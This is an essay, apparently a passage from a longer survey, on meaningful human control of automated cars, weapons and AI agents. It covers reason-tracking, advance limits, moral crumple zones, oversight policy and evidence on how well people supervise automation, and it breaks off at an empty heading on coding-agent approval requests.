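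Other people's reasons spare the user effort in two kinds of case: when practically everyone shares an aim, such as not crashing, and when a rule holds whatever the user wants, such as a speed limit. A designer or lawmaker can settle these matters once, so that millions of users never have to enter them into the system.

The system must respond to the user's own reasons, not just its maker's, when the right behaviour depends on an aim or a fact that differs from person to person or from day to day. The maker of an insulin pump can build in the aim of avoiding dangerously low blood sugar, but cannot know that a particular wearer is about to eat. Similarly, only the thermostat's owner knew about the colleague's visit.

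This also means that a system can be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control. John's car responds to human reasons, and somebody may well be fairly responsible for what it does, but the reasons it responds to are the lawmakers'. A company could likewise build a product that faithfully tracks the company's reasons but hardly responds to the customer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgement, which people may dispute even if they agree on the tracking condition.

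### Scoring ways to overtake a cyclist

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Delft, is the most complete attempt to turn tracking into something a car could compute. It also studies how drivers experience control. Its main example comes from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. Staying behind obeys the law, but it delays the driver and may make the cyclist uneasy.

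Suryana first interviewed experts on automated vehicles about what should guide a car's manoeuvres, and sorted their answers into thirteen categories of reasons. The experts put safety first. They often mentioned efficiency, comfort and public acceptance alongside it, but rarely gave these more weight. They treated obeying traffic rules as a conditional duty, and often ranked it lower when it conflicted with other aims.

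For the simulation, Suryana gave one reason to each of three people. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. Each reason becomes a function that gives a score between 0 and 1 at every moment of a planned path:

- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is in its own lane. Otherwise it is e^(−0.2*d*), where *d* is the number of metres the car is over the centre line.
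- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. It then falls as e^(−0.2*t*), where *t* is the number of extra seconds, and returns to 1 when the car is more than 12 metres away.
- The cyclist's score is 1 when the car is more than 8 metres away. Within that distance it is e^(−0.2*m*) × e^(−0.2*s*), where *m* is how many metres closer than 8 the car is, and *s* is how many seconds beyond 5 it has spent that close.

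The distances and times are those Suryana uses in a companion simulation, based on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave. The exponential curve reflects the idea that people's tolerance falls quickly once a situation passes a certain limit. The score of a whole path *T* is then

S(*T*) = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is one person's average score over the path, and each w is that person's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal, shrinks as they become less equal, and is 0 if anyone has zero weight.

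As a simplified example with invented positions, suppose the car has been within 12 metres of the cyclist for 12 seconds, and within 8 metres for the last 7 of those seconds. It is now 6 metres behind. Two seconds later it is passing the cyclist, and two seconds after that it is back in its lane and well ahead.

| Moment | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m behind, in lane | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
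| Passing 3 m away, 1 m over the line | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 13 m ahead, in lane | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

At the first moment, for example, the driver has waited 2 seconds too long, so the driver's score is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. With equal weights, the overtaking path scores (0.94 + 0.71 + 0.54) / 3, or 0.73. If the car instead stays 6 metres behind for the same four seconds, the averages are 1.00, 0.47 and 0.32, and the score is 0.60, so overtaking scores higher.

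Suryana compared four computer-generated paths. Three overtook the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and one stayed behind. With equal weights, staying behind also scored lowest. The overtake with the smallest gap scored highest, which is a little alarming because one of the three reasons is the cyclist's safety. This may be partly because the scores are averaged over time and a close pass is over quickly. In the worked example, using each person's worst moment instead of their average reverses the result, and staying behind wins by 0.50 to 0.48. Suryana notes that designers could combine the moments differently. That choice is plainly a moral one, as is the decision to treat crossing the line as a matter of degree. Suryana concedes that a police officer might say the car either broke the rule or did not.

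The result depends just as much on the weights. In the worked example, staying behind scores highest once the policymaker's weight passes about 0.79, with the remaining weight split evenly. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of this part of the dissertation, concludes that no path is best under all weightings and that researchers still have to find an empirical basis for the weights. The balance factor cannot change which path scores highest, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. It can only reduce all the scores to zero when somebody has been left out. The calculation does not yet include the experts' ranking, which puts safety first.

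In the companion simulation, the car checks these scores as it drives and looks for a new path when any of them falls below 0.7. Without this check, the car followed the cyclist for the whole trip, which took 35 seconds. When the check was on, the driver's score fell below the limit after about 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

Drivers don't have to watch the road or enter anything for this system to make its choice, because Suryana has assumed how patient they are. Someone rushing to a hospital and someone sightseeing would get the same ten seconds, unless they told the car otherwise or it detected their impatience. The method makes this assumption visible and easy to change, which is an advantage over planners in which it is hidden, but the driver's "reason" in the formula is still a researcher's estimate of what drivers want.

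### Good reasons or actual ones

People often act on bad reasons, so a system that tracked all of their reasons would serve them poorly. As Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that systems should track normative reasons, the considerations that really count in favour of an action. Motivating reasons are the ones a person acts on. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative one. The plans and intentions on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale are mostly motivating reasons.

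Veluwenkamp bases his case on guidance control itself. A person with a severe addiction does act on a reason, the desire for the drug. But they lack the ability to act on the good reasons to stop, and this is why we may excuse them. If the theory of responsibility is about good reasons, a theory of control derived from it should be too.

Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away their child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, so a car that tracked only good reasons would refuse. Most people would find that intolerable, although they would be glad if the car refused a passenger's order to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. Kozlovski sees a partial solution in a proposal by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including Veluwenkamp, that designers define a "moral operational design domain". This sets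 out in advance the morally significant situations a system may handle and the values it must respect there. A car's domain could forbid driving across lawns except in an emergency, and exclude any judgement of the passenger's destination.

This answer also requires less of the user. The car needs only an address to follow the gambler's instruction, but it would need information about the addiction, the child and the bank account to assess whether the trip is good for the gambler, and its assessment might still be wrong. Limiting the moral questions a system handles therefore limits the personal information it needs, and it leaves the decision to gamble with the gambler.

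On Veluwenkamp's reading, tracking may be unable to show who is responsible for a crash. If, as classical utilitarians hold, a good moral reason for one person is a reason for everybody, the reasons a car tracks belong no more to the driver than to the designer. Veluwenkamp would rather accept this limit and let the tracing condition alone determine responsibility. Little seems to be lost, since tracing already requires a particular person who understands the system.

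### Reasons that do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's own objection is that a system can identify every relevant reason and still have no best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

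Tracking is difficult when reasons can't be measured in the same unit, because there may be no correct answer for the system to follow. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to deal with mutinous soldiers by giving each grievance and each risk a number and adding them up. The numbers would look precise but have no basis, because justice and deterrence have no common unit. Tracing is difficult too. If software recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons for another are just as respectable, the doctor has to answer for the choice. The first patient's younger age does not explain why age should have decided it.

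Kozlovski criticizes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale for false precision. This seems partly unfair, because they say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and one can rank things without a unit of measurement. The criticism applies much better to Suryana's method, which adds a cyclist's unease to a driver's impatience as if both were measured in the same unit.

A defender of tracking can also say that the condition requires behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, but doesn't require those reasons to identify a single best action. If the reasons permit either staying behind the cyclist or passing with a wide gap, a car tracks them by doing either, but not by passing within a hand's breadth. This defence works in such cases, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the choice among the permitted options.

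Kozlovski outlines three possible ways to make that choice, without developing any of them in detail:

- Designers can replace a vague standard with a more exact one. Suryana's equal weights do this in effect. It costs the user nothing, but the designer's choice is partly arbitrary, and a doctor or driver who has to answer for the result needs to know about it.
- A person can commit to one option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. The choice is then truly that person's, but they have to stop and make it.
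- The system can decline to make a recommendation when the reasons run out. If such cases are as common as Kozlovski believes, the user would be deciding constantly, and the system would not be much use.

In an automated car, a driver could make a commitment through a setting. Choosing once to wait behind cyclists takes a few seconds of thought, and the car's later waiting can be traced to that choice. But drivers have no right to compromise cyclists' safety, so lawmakers would still have to set the smallest gap at which any car may pass.

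## The view that control is exercised before use, by deployers and designers

A driver who sets a car once to wait behind cyclists has decided what it will do each time it meets one. Two groups of writers want much more control over machines to work this way, with the hard thinking done before the machine starts. Wood and some engineers argue that a person who sets good limits in advance already has control and need not watch. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, are more concerned with fairness. They argue that the people who design and buy a system should bear more of the burden, because they usually have far more power over it than the person left in charge of it.

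### Limits on place, time and target

Wood defends weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. The argument relies on Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people write those rules. Wood holds that control requires a person only in the policy loop.

The main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The deployer can work around this weakness by keeping the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or by launching it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may still be in the field. Range also limits what the weapon can attack, since one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. The weapon can also switch itself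 off after an hour.

The deployer also chooses the target settings, and can require all the sensors to agree before the weapon fires. A tank barely shakes soft ground, so it may make sense to turn the vibration sensor off there. Where there are many kinds of heavy vehicle nearby, the deployer can add a camera and upload a list of markings that identify vehicles the weapon must never attack.

Each limit rules out some of what the weapon could do. Wood regards the weapon as an extension of the deployer's will once the deployer can reasonably foresee what it might still do. A soldier who wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed, and sends a weapon that can do it, has willed each of those strikes without seeing any of the vehicles.

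Wood compares the risk that the weapon will still hit a bulldozer to the risk a soldier takes by throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that a civilian might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not everything that follows from throwing it. If control required certainty about outcomes, a rifleman would lose control of the rifle whenever the wind gusted. Wood also thinks that control over each "individual attack" is an impossible standard. It could rule out even old weapons that scatter many charges over an area, because nobody can know what each charge will hit.

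Wood assumes that deployers act in good faith, excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, and requires deployers to be competent, which means knowing the sensors, the soil and the working hours of local farmers. The effort therefore moves to an earlier time and probably to a larger staff.

Wood is less convincing on what happens when the deployer lacks this knowledge. Wood writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. But Wood also says that a machine extends a person's will only if that person can reasonably foresee the results. If blind firing counts as control, then control gives us grounds to blame the shooter but does little to protect anyone nearby.

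### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood believes that a weapon nobody can recall may be under better control than software that only gives advice. Armies use such software to sort through intelligence and suggest targets, which an officer then approves or rejects. Officers who come to trust the software more than themselves stop judging its suggestions. In Wood's terms, they have offloaded their will to it, even though every strike still needs their approval.

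One reply is that a senior officer chose the software's settings in advance, as the deployer of a weapon does, so the software should count as an extension of that officer's will. Wood answers that the deployer of an off-the-loop weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand because they cannot change anything later. With advisory software, people enter the process only after the software has made a recommendation.

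This answer is slightly too simple. A tired deployer can copy last week's settings without thinking, and Wood accepts that good design and training can make advisory software improve an officer's judgement. The distinction therefore applies better to ways of using a machine than to kinds of machine. It also applies easily to AI agents. Someone who thinks carefully about an agent's budget and list of forbidden actions before setting them is extending their will, while someone who accepts whatever the agent proposes is offloading it, even if the agent asks for permission at every step.

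### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has had a policy of this kind since 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The judgement may concern when, where, how and why to use a weapon, and need not involve steering it.

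Much of the directive fits Wood's view. It requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. The second option involves a person again, but only when the limits set beforehand have proved inadequate.

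The directive also makes the organisation responsible for some of the judgement. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

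Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision repeated the phrase about appropriate judgment without clearing up its ambiguity. By 2026, people inside the government were also pressing for change. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing in May that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, agreed that the policy needed updating and expected it to change more often from now on.

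In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the department met it.

Congress and the military are meanwhile moving in different directions. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a draft law in June that would make the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. Such a law would apparently rule out the weapons that Wood defends, but Liang called its path through Congress uncertain. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military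 Targets*, the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Calling a play

Engineers reached a similar idea from the practical problem of how one person can direct several machines without being overwhelmed. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a solution in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They observed that people delegate to each other much more flexibly than to machines. An American football coach, for example, calls a play by name, and every player knows what to do. The coach can also change one detail of the play, and the players adapt the rest to what the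 other side does.

A delegation interface works in the same way. The user and the system share a set of named plans, each broken down into smaller tasks. The user calls a plan and can leave it as it is or adjust parts of it. They can set a goal, require or forbid steps, or say which of two conflicting aims matters more. The system fills in what the user leaves open. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype called Playbook for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

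They acknowledged that, for a given level of competence, a system can reduce the user's workload only by becoming less predictable to the user. By competence they meant the ability of the person and machine together to do the right thing in varying circumstances. Someone has to adapt the plan to the circumstances, and if the system does this to spare the user the work, the user does not know in advance what it will choose.

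Suppose a rescue coordinator sends a drone to look for a missing hiker. The play "search the valley" leaves five things open: height, speed, search pattern, what to do if the drone spots a person, and when to turn back. Each has three sensible options, so there are 243 (3⁵) possible flights. Suppose the drone and the coordinator are equally good at picking the options that suit the weather and terrain.

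| What the coordinator sets | Choices to make | Flights still possible |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 1 |
| Two of the five | 2 | 27 |
| None | 0 | 243 |

The search is equally good in every row. The coordinator can have little work or a predictable drone, but not both, because each choice they skip triples the number of possible flights. A simpler drone that always flies the same route would be predictable without requiring any choices, but it would be less competent because it would fly too high to see anything in fog.

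Unpredictability causes problems of its own. If the drone suddenly drops to a low height and the coordinator does not know why, they may mistake this for a fault and call the drone back.

A good set of plays can ease the trade-off. Suppose the designers add a version called "search the valley in fog", which fixes both the height and the speed. With that one choice, the coordinator leaves 27 possible flights, whereas setting the height alone would have left 81. But somebody had to work out what a drone should do in fog, and the coordinator had to learn what the name means. A football team likewise spends weeks practising plays that the coach can later call in a few words. The interface saves effort during use because people made the effort earlier, which is worthwhile if they use the same plays many times. For a one-off task, such as having an AI agent cancel a dead relative's subscriptions,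 there may be no suitable play.

Miller and Parasuraman differ from Wood in that their user can usually adjust a play while it is running, so a poor choice at the start need not be final.

### The moral crumple zone

Often one person sets a system's limits and another, nearer the machine, directs it without having had any say in how it works. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal responsibility, despite having had little control over the failure, while the technology and its makers keep their reputations. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

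One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because an indicator light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident was easy to describe as operator error because the operators cut back the cooling, but they were relying on a display that somebody else had designed to show the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

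Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in charge, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public attention focused on the pilots' serious mistakes and overlooked how automation had changed their job and left them less prepared for such a moment.

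A crumple zone can arise without anybody intending it, but it gives companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, because a driver who has agreed to watch the road at all times, or a user who has clicked "allow", is convenient to blame. Asking users for more attention and more approvals may therefore increase their share of the blame without increasing their control.

### Oversight rules and flawed tools

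Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a related criticism of public policy. Of the 41 policies Green reviewed, some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. Green argues that when people cannot do this, the policies still make a doubtful tool look safe enough to adopt and let vendors and agencies blame the overseer for failures.

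In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a sentence passed by a judge who had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not let the score decide the sentence. The court thus permitted the tool partly because judges kept their discretion, although no judge could check how the program had produced a score.

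Green would place the burden on the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify doing so and show evidence that the people it relies on for oversight can provide it. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Institutions also make mistakes, but an agency can spend months testing whether its staff notice errors, which no single official can do while handling cases. The proposal is harder to apply to consumer products. A company that sells driver assistance or an AI agent does not ordinarily need democratic approval, so a regulator would have to require the evidence instead.

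### Sharing control among designers, organisations and users

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to work out who should share the burden of control with the user, for autonomous systems of every kind. The paper draws on work about weapons, cars and surgery. Its framework breaks a system into its parts and connects each part to the people and processes that influence it, from those close to the machine to those far away.

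Calvert objects to analyses that stop at the operator. For example, a detailed framework for weapons by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik concentrates on the operator and the weapon and leaves out the many other people who shape what the weapon does. Calvert agrees with Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting and argued that control there is spread over a long chain of decisions, many made by people with no direct link to the weapon.

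Calvert builds on work on automated cars in which people exert control from two distances. Vehicle designers, regulators and society act from afar, by deliberately changing how cars work or what the rules allow. The driver acts from close by and gets better with training and experience, and a car that uses AI may also improve as it learns. Suppose such a car keeps misreading faded lane markings. Its designers can correct the software, a regulator can forbid the feature on certain roads, and a company that owns a fleet can switch it off in heavy rain. The driver can practise taking over. The first three measures protect every driver of the car without requiring anything from them during a trip.

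Calvert also describes a method for scoring how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert. Such a score could expose a crumple zone by showing when the person everyone expects to take the blame has the least control.

When control is shared, how much the user has to do can vary with the situation. Calvert reports three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini set out for weapons. In "boxed autonomy" a person confines the system to an operational box, much as Wood proposes. In "supervised autonomy" people monitor it throughout and step in when necessary, and in "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event. Amoroso and Tamburrini later suggested if-then rules for choosing among forms of control. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will do its task, and the "then" part states the human action required. A weapon that targets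 missiles over open sea might need only to be confined to a box, while one that operates near a town would need somebody to approve each attack.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Limits set in advance depend on what the person setting them expects, and circumstances may change afterwards. In the Red Cross's example, a bus that has been carrying troops goes back to carrying civilians. Wood answers that such changes can happen with any weapon, even between firing a bullet and its arrival, and that longer gaps call for greater precautions.

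An example with invented numbers shows how a time limit depends on the deployer's estimate of traffic. Suppose farm vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one appears while Wood's anti-tank weapon is active is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), where *t* is the number of hours. This is about 10% for one hour and 55% for eight. The deployer can make the risk as small as they like by shortening the mission, without watching anything. But if families begin to flee the area on tractors, so that one enters every hour on average, the chance during a one-hour mission rises to 63%. Even if the time limit works as planned, a deployer relying on the old traffic estimate will have accepted a much higher risk than they intended.

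Shorter missions therefore help against bad luck, but much less against a mistaken picture of the situation. A fallback helps more, such as the directive's rule that a weapon unable to stay within its limits must break off or request human input. But the weapon has to detect the problem, and one that misidentifies tractors as tanks will not detect that it has left the conditions its deployer had in mind. Stopping also has to be safe. It usually is for a weapon that has not fired yet, but an insulin pump that stopped whenever something unusual happened could harm its wearer, so its designers have to find a cautious way for it to keep operating.

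Defenders of advance limits can fairly question whether a person on the spot would do better, since someone watching a grainy picture might also mistake the tractor for a tank. But leaving out a supervisor is hard to justify when they would see the difference and have time to act. Wood's argument shows only that control is possible without a supervisor. Wood acknowledges this and adds that the argument should not necessarily count as a case for such weapons.

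### When everyone has a share

The other objection is that if designers, regulators, commanders and users each have some control, each may assume that another will deal with a problem. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Sharing control also makes crumple zones more likely, because when nobody further up has a clear duty, the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the failure.

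Distance between the people involved makes this worse. Human Rights Watch points out that the American directive permits sales of autonomous weapons abroad and that, once they are sold, the United States no longer has exclusive control over them. The officials who approved the weapon and the officer who sets its limits would then work for different governments.

The usual reply is that people can share control without leaving it vague if each person's duties are written down. The tracing condition already requires at least one person who can answer for what the system does. The directive follows this approach by requiring particular officials to approve a weapon twice. Written duties are useful only if people carry them out, and there is some recent evidence from the Pentagon on this.

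In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. The office asked them about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021, including real-time monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon is building more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these gaps are.

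The office that helps teach the principles was also short of staff. KJZZ reports that in February the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

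## Whether people can keep supervising

Assigning someone to monitor a system does not ensure that a person can do it. The view that a person must understand and decide at the moment of action depends heavily on whether people can do this monitoring.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), considers industrial plants where automatic controls have taken over the routine work. Designers automate what they can, which usually leaves the operator to watch the controls and take over when they fail, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

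Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. After years of watching a machine, an expert may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire that knowledge.

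The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. People who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

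Even a perfectly alert operator would struggle to check automatic controls that the owner installed because they do the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". When a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds required an automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Campaigners now make much the same argument about weapons that nobody can supervise.

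### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge explained the mechanism but did not measure the size of the effect. Later researchers tried to, and named it the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis some of them published in 2014, which covered 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned. But they also had poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on, and did worse when the machine failed.

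The evidence on failures was fairly thin. Most studies used students, and only nine measured how well people did the main task by hand after the automation failed. Five of those nine found that more automation made people worse at it. The harm was much greater when the automation chose actions for people instead of only informing them. That fits Bainbridge's account, because making the choices keeps a person informed and in practice.

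Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and the researchers found neither the expected drop in workload nor the expected harm to performance after a failure.

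Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the software helping the crew kept working. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own reports did follow the predicted pattern.

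The first objection is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. The experiment still suggests that good software can help trained people deal with a fault in the equipment they are running. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open. The effect is therefore best supported for people with little training whose automation suddenly fails, a group that includes many people who buy a car with driver assistance.

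### What drivers do

The risk that drivers stop paying attention depends partly on what else they do. A 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation than in manual driving, both with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead and in highly automated cars. Drivers are more tempted to take up other tasks in highly automated cars because they can turn away from the driving, while drivers using cruise control still have to attend to the road.

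Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because research on cars that steer and brake but need constant supervision was inconsistent. Some studies found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Studies also disagreed about whether drivers looked away from the road more.

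Drivers seem to supervise a reliable car less well as they gain experience with it. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which long-term users of Tesla's Autopilot often came to watch the road like passengers, and some slept at the wheel. Tesla had warned users that its more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving Beta, "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

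Suryana and Nordhoff's team used interviews with 103 users of these two systems, which lasted 78 minutes on average. A first analysis, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used 99 of them. A program searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task close to words about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which was their measure of tracking. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

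| The driver | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. In 50 passages about safety, the car did something else, and in 13 of those the drivers still felt safe. Some felt safe because they were ready to take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast. These drivers were supervising in the way that control at the moment of action requires.

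Others felt safe because they trusted the car's judgment over their own. One said the car had picked the faster lane so often, even when another lane looked faster, that it could not be coincidence. That driver may be right about the lanes, but is learning to stop questioning the car. A survey that measures only whether drivers feel safe would group both attitudes together.

Suryana and colleagues also examined tracing in their 2025 analysis. They found that drivers did not follow the safety rules consistently, which affected how clearly responsibility could be assigned. Drivers' differing levels of confidence and the choice between Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta also affected this. The volunteers were not typical drivers, because the researchers recruited them largely through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen users of the beta partly by their safety scores. If even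 these drivers were inconsistent, less careful ones may well be worse, though a later version of the software might give them less to correct.

Interviews capture only what people say they do, so Suryana's dissertation adds a simulator experiment that compared drivers' sense of control with records of their behaviour. The records could show some aspects of tracking in particular events, but not tracing. A hard press on the brake, for instance, suggests that the car was not doing what the driver wanted. But a driver who does nothing may have understood the situation and agreed with the car, or may have been thinking about something else. A camera that checks where drivers are looking cannot distinguish these cases either, because it does not record what they understand.

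One of the propositions Suryana attached to the dissertation is that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Suryana put this forward for debate, but it fits the interviews and Bainbridge's argument. It is also a problem for manufacturers, because a car that keeps its driver nervous would be hard to sell.

### Air defence and the trained operator

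Soldiers who operate air defence systems get far more training than drivers do. At least 89 armed forces use these systems, which detect and track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated functions of 28 such systems and looks closely at four that had brought down airliners or friendly aircraft, including the American Patriot, which killed friendly pilots in Iraq in 2003.

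Bode and Watts found that as armed forces gave more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. This left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator who took no part in identifying an aircraft may have very little time to judge whether the system identified it correctly.

Operators can overlook correct information from a system or accept incorrect information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. In the 2003 Patriot cases, the system wrongly classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews did not correct it. Telling operators to trust the machine less might have saved the pilots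 killed in 2003, but it would not have prevented the 1988 shootdown.

Bode and Watts therefore think that giving a person a veto is not enough. They want operators to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and the situation around them. Operators must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it, and to abort an attack. These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but Bode and Watts want international law to forbid weapons that don't meet them. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient.

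The four systems were chosen for their failures, so they cannot show how often operators succeed, for example by rightly deciding not to fire. But the cases show that training does not remove the problem. They also count against relying only on limits set in advance, because armed forces already use air defence systems in controlled settings.

### Approval requests in a coding agent

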